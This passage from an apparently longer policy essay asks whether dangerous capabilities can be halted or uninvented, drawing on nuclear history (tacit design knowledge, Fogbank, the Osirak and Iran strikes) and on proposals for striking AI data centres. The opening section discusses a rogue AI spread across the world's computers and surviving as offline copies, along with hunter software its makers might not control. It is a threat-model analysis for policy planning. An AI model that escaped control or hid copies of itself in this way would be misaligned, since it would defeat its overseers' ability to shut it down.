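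*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States might use, quickly and without help from other countries, against a dangerous model already running on computers all over the world. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

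The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which produces sudden high voltages in wires. At its strongest the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But it is that strong only over a limited area, around 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

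$$\frac{0.1\times150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=150$$

explosions. Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it. The damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but banks, emergency services and factories depend on it. It would also be very hard, because the network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many of the largest operators are outside the United States. Vermeer thinks it might be easier to disable the root of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root are American.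 But most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored records, and computers could still reach one another by address. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind of program would spread widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively promising but highly speculative. A program able to defeat a capable AI might need so much independence that its makers could not control it either. One advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on.

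Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan a joint response in advance, and that prevention is therefore even more important. He was considering a running AI, but a copy on a disconnected drive in a desk is even harder to get rid of, because it has no long cables to pick up a pulse and neither a network shutdown nor a hunting program would affect it. A government could never be certain it had found the last copy. The fingerprint that identifies a model's exact weights can confirm what is on a drive, but only after an inspector has the drive.

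Once copies of a model have spread, the practical target is the chips that run it. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs several expensive chips and a steady supply of power, which the authorities can cut if they know where it is running. Vermeer left such local measures out of his study because they don't work worldwide, but he expects them to be better than a nuclear pulse wherever the targets are known. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that governments can still act after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

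Chips may not remain a chokepoint for any given level of ability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. If that is still true, some time in 2027 a good gaming computer will be able to run a different, much smaller model that matches Kimi K3.

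## Nuclear weapon designs: what stored plans leave out

Unlike a downloaded copy of LLaMA, which is a working model, a copied bomb design is only a plan. Soviet physicists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 and still took four years to build their own. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the gap between having a design and building a bomb mattered for disarmament, and that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense".

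They thought that designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. The physics is in every university library, but people pick up tacit knowledge by working beside someone who already has it. If all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when they died. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, even a country with a complete set of documents would have to relearn much of the craft.

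### What designers could not write down

Donald MacKenzie reprinted the article in his book *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). The article's first evidence is that the original bomb-makers badly underestimated their task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, saying that the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom were solving engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

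MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories, mostly between 1989 and 1991. By then designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines. They insisted that the programs were only approximations and that knowing when to trust them took experience. One designer had tried to put this experience into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". A new designer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another about seventy.

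In an earlier pause, the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and some senior designers left. Those who remained, especially the younger ones, came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, a test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

Many of the designers opposed a permanent test ban, which gave them a motive for stressing their own judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban agreed that this judgement mattered, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs. A stronger objection is that most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons. Crude weapons leave more room for error, so they may depend less on judgement.

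### How long it took everyone else

If plans were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. They were slower, by the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
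| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few Soviet documents |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American bomb without repeating all the work. The British team could list the parts of the bomb but didn't know how to make all of them, and it eventually changed the design. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to work on both reactors and weapons. By 1952 it had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

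The Soviet team had no one from Los Alamos. Officials asked its leader, Yuli Khariton, why he needed as many as 70 people for the design laboratory, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The stolen description still helped, and spying probably saved one or two years, which is between a fifth and a third of the time the bomb would otherwise have taken.

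These durations are weak evidence about design skill, as the two sociologists admitted. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon, and some countries were in less of a hurry. Other facts suggest that the skill is easier to acquire than the durations imply. Every country's first test seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the craft were very hard to learn without a teacher. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made the step faster than the Americans had. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, failed in its first tests even though it could read Los Alamos's documents, but it had deliberately tried something new.

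MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons why nuclear weapons might be easier to reinvent than they were to invent. The first is that people would know it was possible. Britain's test in 1952 had weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might manage it too. Later teams could also concentrate on methods that had worked, whereas the Americans had pursued several at once. The second reason is that related skills would survive in other work, especially nuclear power. The third is that a government or terrorist group content with a crude weapon might not need most of the lost skills, though nobody is known to have tried the simplest routes.

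Mackenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a weapons programme without preventing it. A slower programme gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to find it. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". But they also wrote that making disarmament permanent is ultimately a political problem.

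### Letting a skill lapse, and paying to keep it

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, similarly accepts that a state determined to rearm at any cost could probably do so. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A country that takes its warheads apart but keeps the pieces and the factories can easily rearm. Rearming is harder once it has closed the factories, and harder still if it has also given up nuclear power.

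Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country has stopped making something but still has the equipment, the organisations and the people who know how to make it. In strong decline, these have scattered or disappeared, and someone would have to reassemble them from what remains. He thinks weak decline tends to become strong decline unless a government works to prevent it.

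His best example is American nuclear testing, which ended in 1992. From 1993 the government required its laboratories to be able to test again within two to three years. They held exercises and kept a list of retired experts. But a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. It quoted a retired Los Alamos official who thought that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The Energy Department had been more optimistic in 2017, when it planned on six to ten months for a simple test, with waivers and simplified procedures. The two views can be reconciled, because a test that only has to produce an explosion takes much less skill than one that has to produce good measurements.

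Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke described in 2012 how an institution can resist this kind of decay. In Ritchie's summary, once the weapons laboratories could no longer test, they built expensive new research facilities, came to rely on computer simulation, and redefined their job as looking after the existing weapons. Sims and Henke call this repair. In their view, people have to keep maintaining and revising knowledge about weapons, even in good times.

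This answers part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. They were right that the skill fades without practice, but an institution with enough money can replace one kind of practice with another. Los Alamos still does this. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching people about weapons and a research centre that preserves old knowledge. Uninvention therefore requires the government to stop paying for this work as well as halt production. Ritchie expects that in a disarmed world the government would gradually lose the will to pay.

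Skilled people may also move to another country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped fund science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. The centres kept the scientists' general skills in use, but made them less likely to sell their weapons skills.

### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by its submarines. Factories made Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped, and the government later dismantled all of them except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank.

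The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (GAO, 2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider substituting a material that was easier to make.

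The NNSA then carried out little of this plan properly. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, so the staff had half the planned time to learn. Money for the pilot plant went to other warheads. The NNSA dropped the substitute at first, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again and partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. Yet the NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

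In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
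| Keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready | $24 million |

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traced the trouble to an impurity that the original process had depended on and the modern process removed. The original makers did not know the impurity mattered, so their records left it out, and better record-keeping might not have helped. An experienced worker might not have known either, so strictly speaking this was not even tacit knowledge. The old factory made good Fogbank partly by luck, and its staff had no reason to find out why their process worked until somebody tried to do it differently.

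People drew opposite lessons from the episode. Some used it to argue that the old warheads could not last and the country should design new ones. Nukewatch thought it showed that existing programmes could cope once they gave the problem enough attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also rejected the claim that the W76 delays showed a decline in American nuclear expertise. GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay in the programme.

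By May 2009 a government spokesman was saying that all the Fogbank issues had been resolved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion the NNSA then expected to spend on the W76 programme. So a rich government that had lost its factory, most of its experts and most of its records finished about a year late. But it still had the pilot plant, the old warheads and several laboratories of scientists, which is much more than a country that had really disarmed would have.

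### How much of AI development is tacit?

A training recipe is easier to preserve than Fogbank. A computer follows stored code exactly, so every copy of the code preserves even the essential steps and settings whose importance the programmers never noticed. The nearest equivalent to the impurity is something the code depends on but doesn't contain, such as a quirk of one generation of chips, a particular version of another program, or a command typed by hand and never saved. A careful archivist could keep most of these, although the chips would eventually wear out.

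Much of the knowledge that outsiders lack is also secret rather than tacit. When the Brown University students rebuilt GPT-2, they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, though OpenAI could have told them. A thief who took the whole recipe would have had the cleaning program too.

Judgement is harder to store. Researchers usually have more ideas than chips to test them on, so they try ideas on small models and judge which results will hold at a larger size. Andrej Karpathy found that tuning on smaller models often didn't transfer, even to a model as small as GPT-2. A frontier developer faces the same problem with far more money at stake, and like a weapons designer, it can run very few full-scale tests.

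Running a large training job takes a different kind of skill. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and some will fail. If the model suddenly gets worse, an engineer has to work out whether the cause is a faulty chip, bad data or a poor setting, and whether to go back to an earlier saved version. The logs record what the engineer did, but seldom the reasons for ruling out the alternatives.

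Someone repeating an old training run on the same type of chips needs less of this judgement, because the original team's choices are already in the code. They mainly need the skill to keep the run going. Someone who has different chips, or wants a better model than the archived one, needs much more judgement.

A ban on large training runs would stop people from practising these skills at full scale, much as the end of nuclear testing did for weapons designers. But I expect the skills would decay slowly, and all three of MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualifications apply.

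Everyone knows that frontier models are possible. People who run today's models or train small ones would maintain related skills, as nuclear engineers do. Better methods may also make it cheaper to reach the same ability. Most people who have trained frontier models learned how within the past decade, so a government that lifted the ban after ten or twenty years could hire many of them back.

### Skill that fits in a file

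In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human skill into intelligent machines. Deep learning has since got around part of the barrier, because nobody has to put a skill into words before a machine can learn it.

AI agents now have some of the skills used in AI research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day.

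The agents' output does not show that they worked independently. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, pointed out that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Researchers were running more experiments than before, but they also had more computing power, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the agents.

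The Rundown AI also noted that the agents were doing more of the troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs. Those tasks are part of keeping a large run going, which is one of the skills that written records preserve worst. But researchers still decide what the agents work on.

An agent that completed half of its tasks without help would still be unlikely to rebuild a laboratory's work by itself. If a project consists of *n* tasks and the agent completes each with probability *p*, it finishes them all with probability

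$$p^{n}.$$

For five tasks at 50 per cent, that is about 3 per cent. But an agent can try again. If it gets *k* attempts at each task and can tell when it has succeeded, the probability becomes

$$\left(1-(1-p)^{k}\right)^{n},$$

which is about 51 per cent with three attempts. This is too optimistic, because an agent that fails at a task once is likely to fail at it again for the same reason. Still, it shows why modest improvements matter, and why a few experienced people who can rescue the agent when it gets stuck would make a great difference.

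A model with these skills changes the argument about uninvention, because its judgement is stored in a file of weights. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi described took their judgement with them when they retired. Nobody can read the model's skill out of its weights, so in one sense it is still tacit, but anyone with the file can copy it exactly and run it decades later on suitable chips. The owner could also run many copies at once, whereas Los Alamos needed years to train each new designer.

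The stored model's training data might not include its developer's private methods, and would not include anything discovered later. But the model could read the archived code, explain it to people who had never trained a large model, adapt it to new chips and run experiments to fill the gaps. A government that had kept such a model through a twenty-year halt would not need to find the original researchers.

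The date of a halt therefore matters. In 2019, the skill needed to build GPT-2's successors was almost entirely in people's heads, and much of it might have faded during a long ban. A halt in 2026 would leave part of that skill in the weights of existing models, some of which anyone can download. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models would also keep some of it. To let the know-how decay, a government would have to control both the models that can do research and the recipes for making them. If it couldn't, it would have to rely on controlling the chips, which AI agents run on and use for their experiments.

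## Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025: bombing a programme before it is finished

Weapons skills take decades to fade, and only if a government stops paying for them. A government that fears a rival's programme can bomb it instead of waiting. Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025. Historians can say a good deal about what the bombing achieved in Iraq, because the programme is over and several of its scientists have described it. Even inspectors don't know what is left of Iran's programme.

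### A reactor outside Baghdad

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. The attack took less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

Israel first tried to stop Iraq's reactor project without an air strike. Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, lists appeals to France, leaks to the press, a bomb in the French warehouse where the reactor's core was awaiting shipment, and the assassination of three scientists. None of these stopped the project. Iran also raided the reactor site at Tuwaitha in September 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq, but hit only secondary buildings. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin,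 then decided to strike before the reactor began operating, because bombing it later might have released radioactive material.

*The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, found that the bombs had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room. Many underground components had suffered little or no damage, and the CIA thought the French could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. Iraq also kept the highly enriched uranium that France had supplied as fuel, though international inspectors continued to check it.

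How close Iraq was to a bomb depends first on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The reactor was poorly suited to making it. Iraq had asked France for a different type, which could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects several estimates of Osirak's possible output, all of which assume that nobody noticed Iraq making the plutonium. The right-hand column divides 5 kg, the least that a bomb of the most sophisticated design needs, by each estimate.

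| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical and thought one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The CIA noted that surrounding the core with natural uranium might raise the output to 10 kg a year, but strongly believed that the inspectors or the French would detect this.

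Somebody would almost certainly have noticed if Iraq had tried to make plutonium for a bomb at Osirak. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on the site every day. It would also have used far more fuel than research, and France supplied the fuel. Most of the experts Reiter cites therefore thought that Iraq could not have built a bomb with Osirak.

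Israel's government saw the matter differently, partly because Iraq had been calling for Israel's elimination for decades. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), which draws on declassified papers, reports that when the Americans asked for evidence, Israel answered with vague worst-case scenarios. American officials could find no sign of the secret bunker that Israelis said lay beneath the reactor. Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, was telling his aides in private that he wanted nuclear weapons to confront Israel, but historians learned of this from archives that the United States captured after invading Iraq in 2003.

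### The programme that followed

Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could keep visiting Tuwaitha and confirming that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to give new buildings walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing.

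For *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists. She found that before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon was "both directionless and disorganized", with no staff or budget of its own. She concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, because without a reactor the scientists had to enrich uranium.

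The new programme was much larger. Reiter says it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), which describes what UN inspectors found, also gives 7,000 scientists, along with 20,000 other workers, but puts the programme's value at $5 billion to $10 billion for the decade after the raid. So the seventeenfold rise in scientists is probably the better guide to its growth, although many of them were there because enriching uranium took more work than running a French reactor would have.

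Outsiders saw none of this growth. In June 1983, almost two years after Jafar's return, the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. Before the raid, French technicians had filed daily reports from inside the country's most important nuclear site.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and plans for 1,000 more. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, expected it to have enough for two bombs by 1995. Iraq also had to design the weapon. The Federation of American Scientists cites one opinion that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years, and another that Iraq could have built a crude one within 6 to 24 months by seizing the French fuel. Iraq tried to use that fuel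 shortly before the 1991 Gulf War but ran out of time.

By then Saddam had invaded Kuwait, and the war that followed ended his programme. The American-led bombing missed significant parts of it because the planners didn't know they existed. UN inspectors found and dismantled the rest.

### Did the raid buy time?

Israel first claimed that its raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and in 2002 the former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, granted that the raid only delayed Saddam, but argued that the delay was long enough to leave him without a bomb in 1991, and that sanctions and inspections then kept him from ever getting one.

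Jeremy Tamsett argued in detail that Iraq could not solve the problems of enriching uranium, but could have continued with plutonium if Osirak had been left intact. Reiter answers that Tamsett puts the reactor's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq could not have turned plutonium into a bomb by 1991 either. Its scientists still had trouble with the explosives that squeeze the core and with making a weapon small enough to deliver, and these problems would have arisen with either material.

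Reiter's argument about the reactor is stronger, but it is harder to say what Saddam would have done if Israel had left him alone. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the reactor was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq ever acquired a better reactor without inspectors. If so, Iraq might have had more trained scientists in the 1990s, and been more dangerous, if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Iraq did begin planning a secret reactor in 1985, but the plans never got beyond theoretical studies and relied partly on components salvaged from Osirak. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist, reported that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb as early as December 1979, but former colleagues and one of Hamza's own co-authors accused him of exaggerating.

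The official American investigation after the 2003 invasion, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), concluded that both the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor drove the Iraqis to secret enrichment. France never rebuilt Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. The CIA's estimate implies that Iraq might have had its reactor back by 1984 if it had had a willing supplier.

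Pollack's argument also depends on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody could have predicted in 1981. The argument can still hold, because one reason to want a delay is that something else may stop the programme in the meantime. But if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, Iraq might well have had a bomb by the later 1990s, and people would now remember the raid as what provoked Iraq to build it.

### Sixteen attacks

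In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2012) draw on two of their own studies, one about why states attack nuclear facilities and one about the consequences. The second, from 2011, covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They counted any use of force by a state against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme if the purpose was to delay the bomb. They considered an attack successful if the target then needed longer to become able to build one.

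They separated peacetime attacks from wartime ones. The peacetime attacks, including Israel's bombing of Osirak and of a reactor in Syria in 2007, caused some delay, but not much. The wartime attacks included the Allied operations against the heavy-water plant in Norway, Iran's raid on Tuwaitha, Iraq's attacks on Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, and the Gulf War strikes. These were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were.

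Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that attacks worked best when the attacker struck long before the target was close to a bomb. But that is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law, because the threat is still distant. The finding rests on few cases, and historians disagree about whether one of the most important, the attack on Osirak, delayed Iraq's programme at all.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a short Belfer Center brief based on her article, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why timing might matter. A country just starting a nuclear programme may find rebuilding too expensive, or find no one willing to sell it the equipment. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel has the skills to rebuild, and it has influential people who don't want their investment wasted. Attacking it may speed up its work on a bomb. Attacking a country between these two stages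 could either set its programme back or speed it up.

Syria's nuclear programme was at an early stage, and North Korean engineers had designed its reactor. Ramberg writes that bombing a reactor can end a programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq had trained physicists and oil money, so it could start again by another route.

A simple calculation shows how a strike can fail even if every bomb hits its target. Suppose that a country is *W* years from a bomb at its present pace, that replacing what the strike destroys takes *D* years of work at that pace, and that the country afterwards works *m* times as fast. The time bought is

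$$\frac{W+D}{m}-W.$$

Suppose a country is six years from a bomb when a strike destroys three years of its work. If it continues at the same pace, it finishes three years late. If the attack makes it work 1.5 times as fast, it needs (6 + 3)/1.5 = 6 years, so the strike causes no delay. If it doubles its pace, it finishes a year and a half earlier than it would have without the strike.

*D* depends on how scarce the destroyed equipment is, so a single imported reactor is a good target. *m* depends on politics. A country that was never going to build a bomb has no finite *W*, so a strike cannot delay the bomb and might lead the country to build one. Braut-Hegghammer's account puts Iraq close to this case. In 2011 she worried that it applied to Iran too, because Iran's leaders seemed not to have agreed on whether they wanted a weapon.

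### Iran after the strikes

Iran's enrichment plants had already survived a cyberattack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges at the Natanz plant until many of them broke. A worm can get into an underground hall without a bomb, and the engineers may not realise for some time that they are under attack. But once they have cleaned the computers, they can install new centrifuges. Ramberg judged that cyberattacks on the centrifuges had delayed Iran by only months.

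On 13 June 2025 Israel began a much larger attack on Iran. Its targets included missile bases, nuclear sites, nuclear scientists and military personnel, according to Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025). The United States joined later with heavy bombs meant for buried targets such as Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

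Officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme. The White House said the strikes had "obliterated" it, but RUSI's *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025) points out that American and even Israeli intelligence assessments were more conservative. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. The estimates differed partly because "delay" could mean the time needed to repair the plants, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb or to build a usable arsenal, and these would take very different amounts of time. In RUSI's view, Iran would need to do more than rebuild its programme to have a nuclear deterrent.

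The largest uncertainty is the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the attack began. By the agency's usual yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The agency said in its September 2026 report that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

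Sixty per cent sounds well short of the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer, but most of the work is already done. Enriching uranium means removing the other atoms from around the uranium-235. If a fraction *x* of the atoms are uranium-235, then every seven of those atoms have

$$\frac{7(1-x)}{x}$$

others mixed in with them. In natural uranium, where *x* is 0.007, there are 993 others. At 60 per cent there are about five, and at 90 per cent about one. The plants had therefore removed 988 of the unwanted atoms, and only about four more have to go. Engineers use a more exact measure of effort, which allows for the uranium-235 lost in the waste, and it also puts the finished share at about 99 per cent.

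So the bombs may have wrecked the plants but left most of their enrichment work intact. A much smaller plant could do the remaining enrichment, which is why inspectors care so much about one at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

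Iran has not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025 since the attacks. In the three months before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, the agency inspected only Bushehr, a power station that Iraq bombed in the 1980s but that was undamaged in the 2025 campaign. The agency sees no technical reason why inspectors could not return to the other sites. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

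A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. Ramberg warned in 2012 that anyone who bombed Iran would have to be ready to bomb it again, perhaps several times, unless Iran let inspectors finish the job.

In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting, which required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). By November they had not settled the matter. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described new talks, but President Trump also said that a deal to end the war was unnecessary, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists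 Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief had repeated that the uranium would not leave the country.

Iran had not tested a bomb by then, so the strikes have not had the worst result their critics feared, but no one can yet say that they worked. Two years after the Osirak strike, the CIA had still seen no sign of a weapons programme in Iraq, and it had better access there than the IAEA now has to the bombed sites in Iran.

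### Would it work on a data centre?

A frontier AI project has some of Osirak's weaknesses. It needs a very large and expensive building, full of chips that only a few companies can make, and a power supply that is hard to hide from a satellite. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak mattered at least as much as the damage to it. Similarly, if an attack destroyed the AI project's chips and the companies that make them refused to sell the owner more, the loss could set the project back by years.

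Timing would matter even more in a strike on an AI project than it did for Begin. Bombing a fuelled reactor is dangerous but still destroys it, whereas bombing a data centre after training has finished leaves the weights intact in any backup stored elsewhere. Even halfway through a training run, engineers will have saved the weights many times, and with enough spare chips at another site they might lose only a few days of work.

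Iran's enriched uranium resembles a model's weights in that both take a large facility to produce and are small enough to move. But uranium cannot be copied, so if inspectors found all 440.9 kg and shipped it abroad, Iran would have to enrich a new stock from the beginning. A developer who handed over a set of weights could still have copies.

Israel could stop Iraq's work on plutonium by hitting one reactor. Large AI companies use several data centres, so an attacker would have to hit more buildings. Many of these also serve ordinary customers, so the attack would cut off businesses, and perhaps hospitals, that have nothing to do with the project. Private owners may also be foreign, or from the attacker's own country. But a company has shareholders and insurers, so it might give up after an attack that would only have made Saddam more determined.

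Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb of a given design needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. Suppose that a destroyed data centre takes 18 months to replace and that better methods halve the compute requirement every 8.4 months, the average across the 231 language models mentioned earlier. By the time the new centre opens, the project needs only

$$2^{-18/8.4}\approx 0.23$$

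of the original computing power to reach the same capability. The owner could build a centre less than a quarter of the size, or rent the capacity in several places where nobody is looking for it. The rate may be slower for a frontier model, and researchers without chips would make fewer discoveries themselves, but they could use those that others published.

Attackers would also have trouble monitoring the rebuilding. A satellite can show that a new data centre is going up and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Somebody would have to get inside or measure what the chips are doing, which a government whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to allow. Some strategists nevertheless want governments to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, hoping the threat will make an attack unnecessary.

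## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

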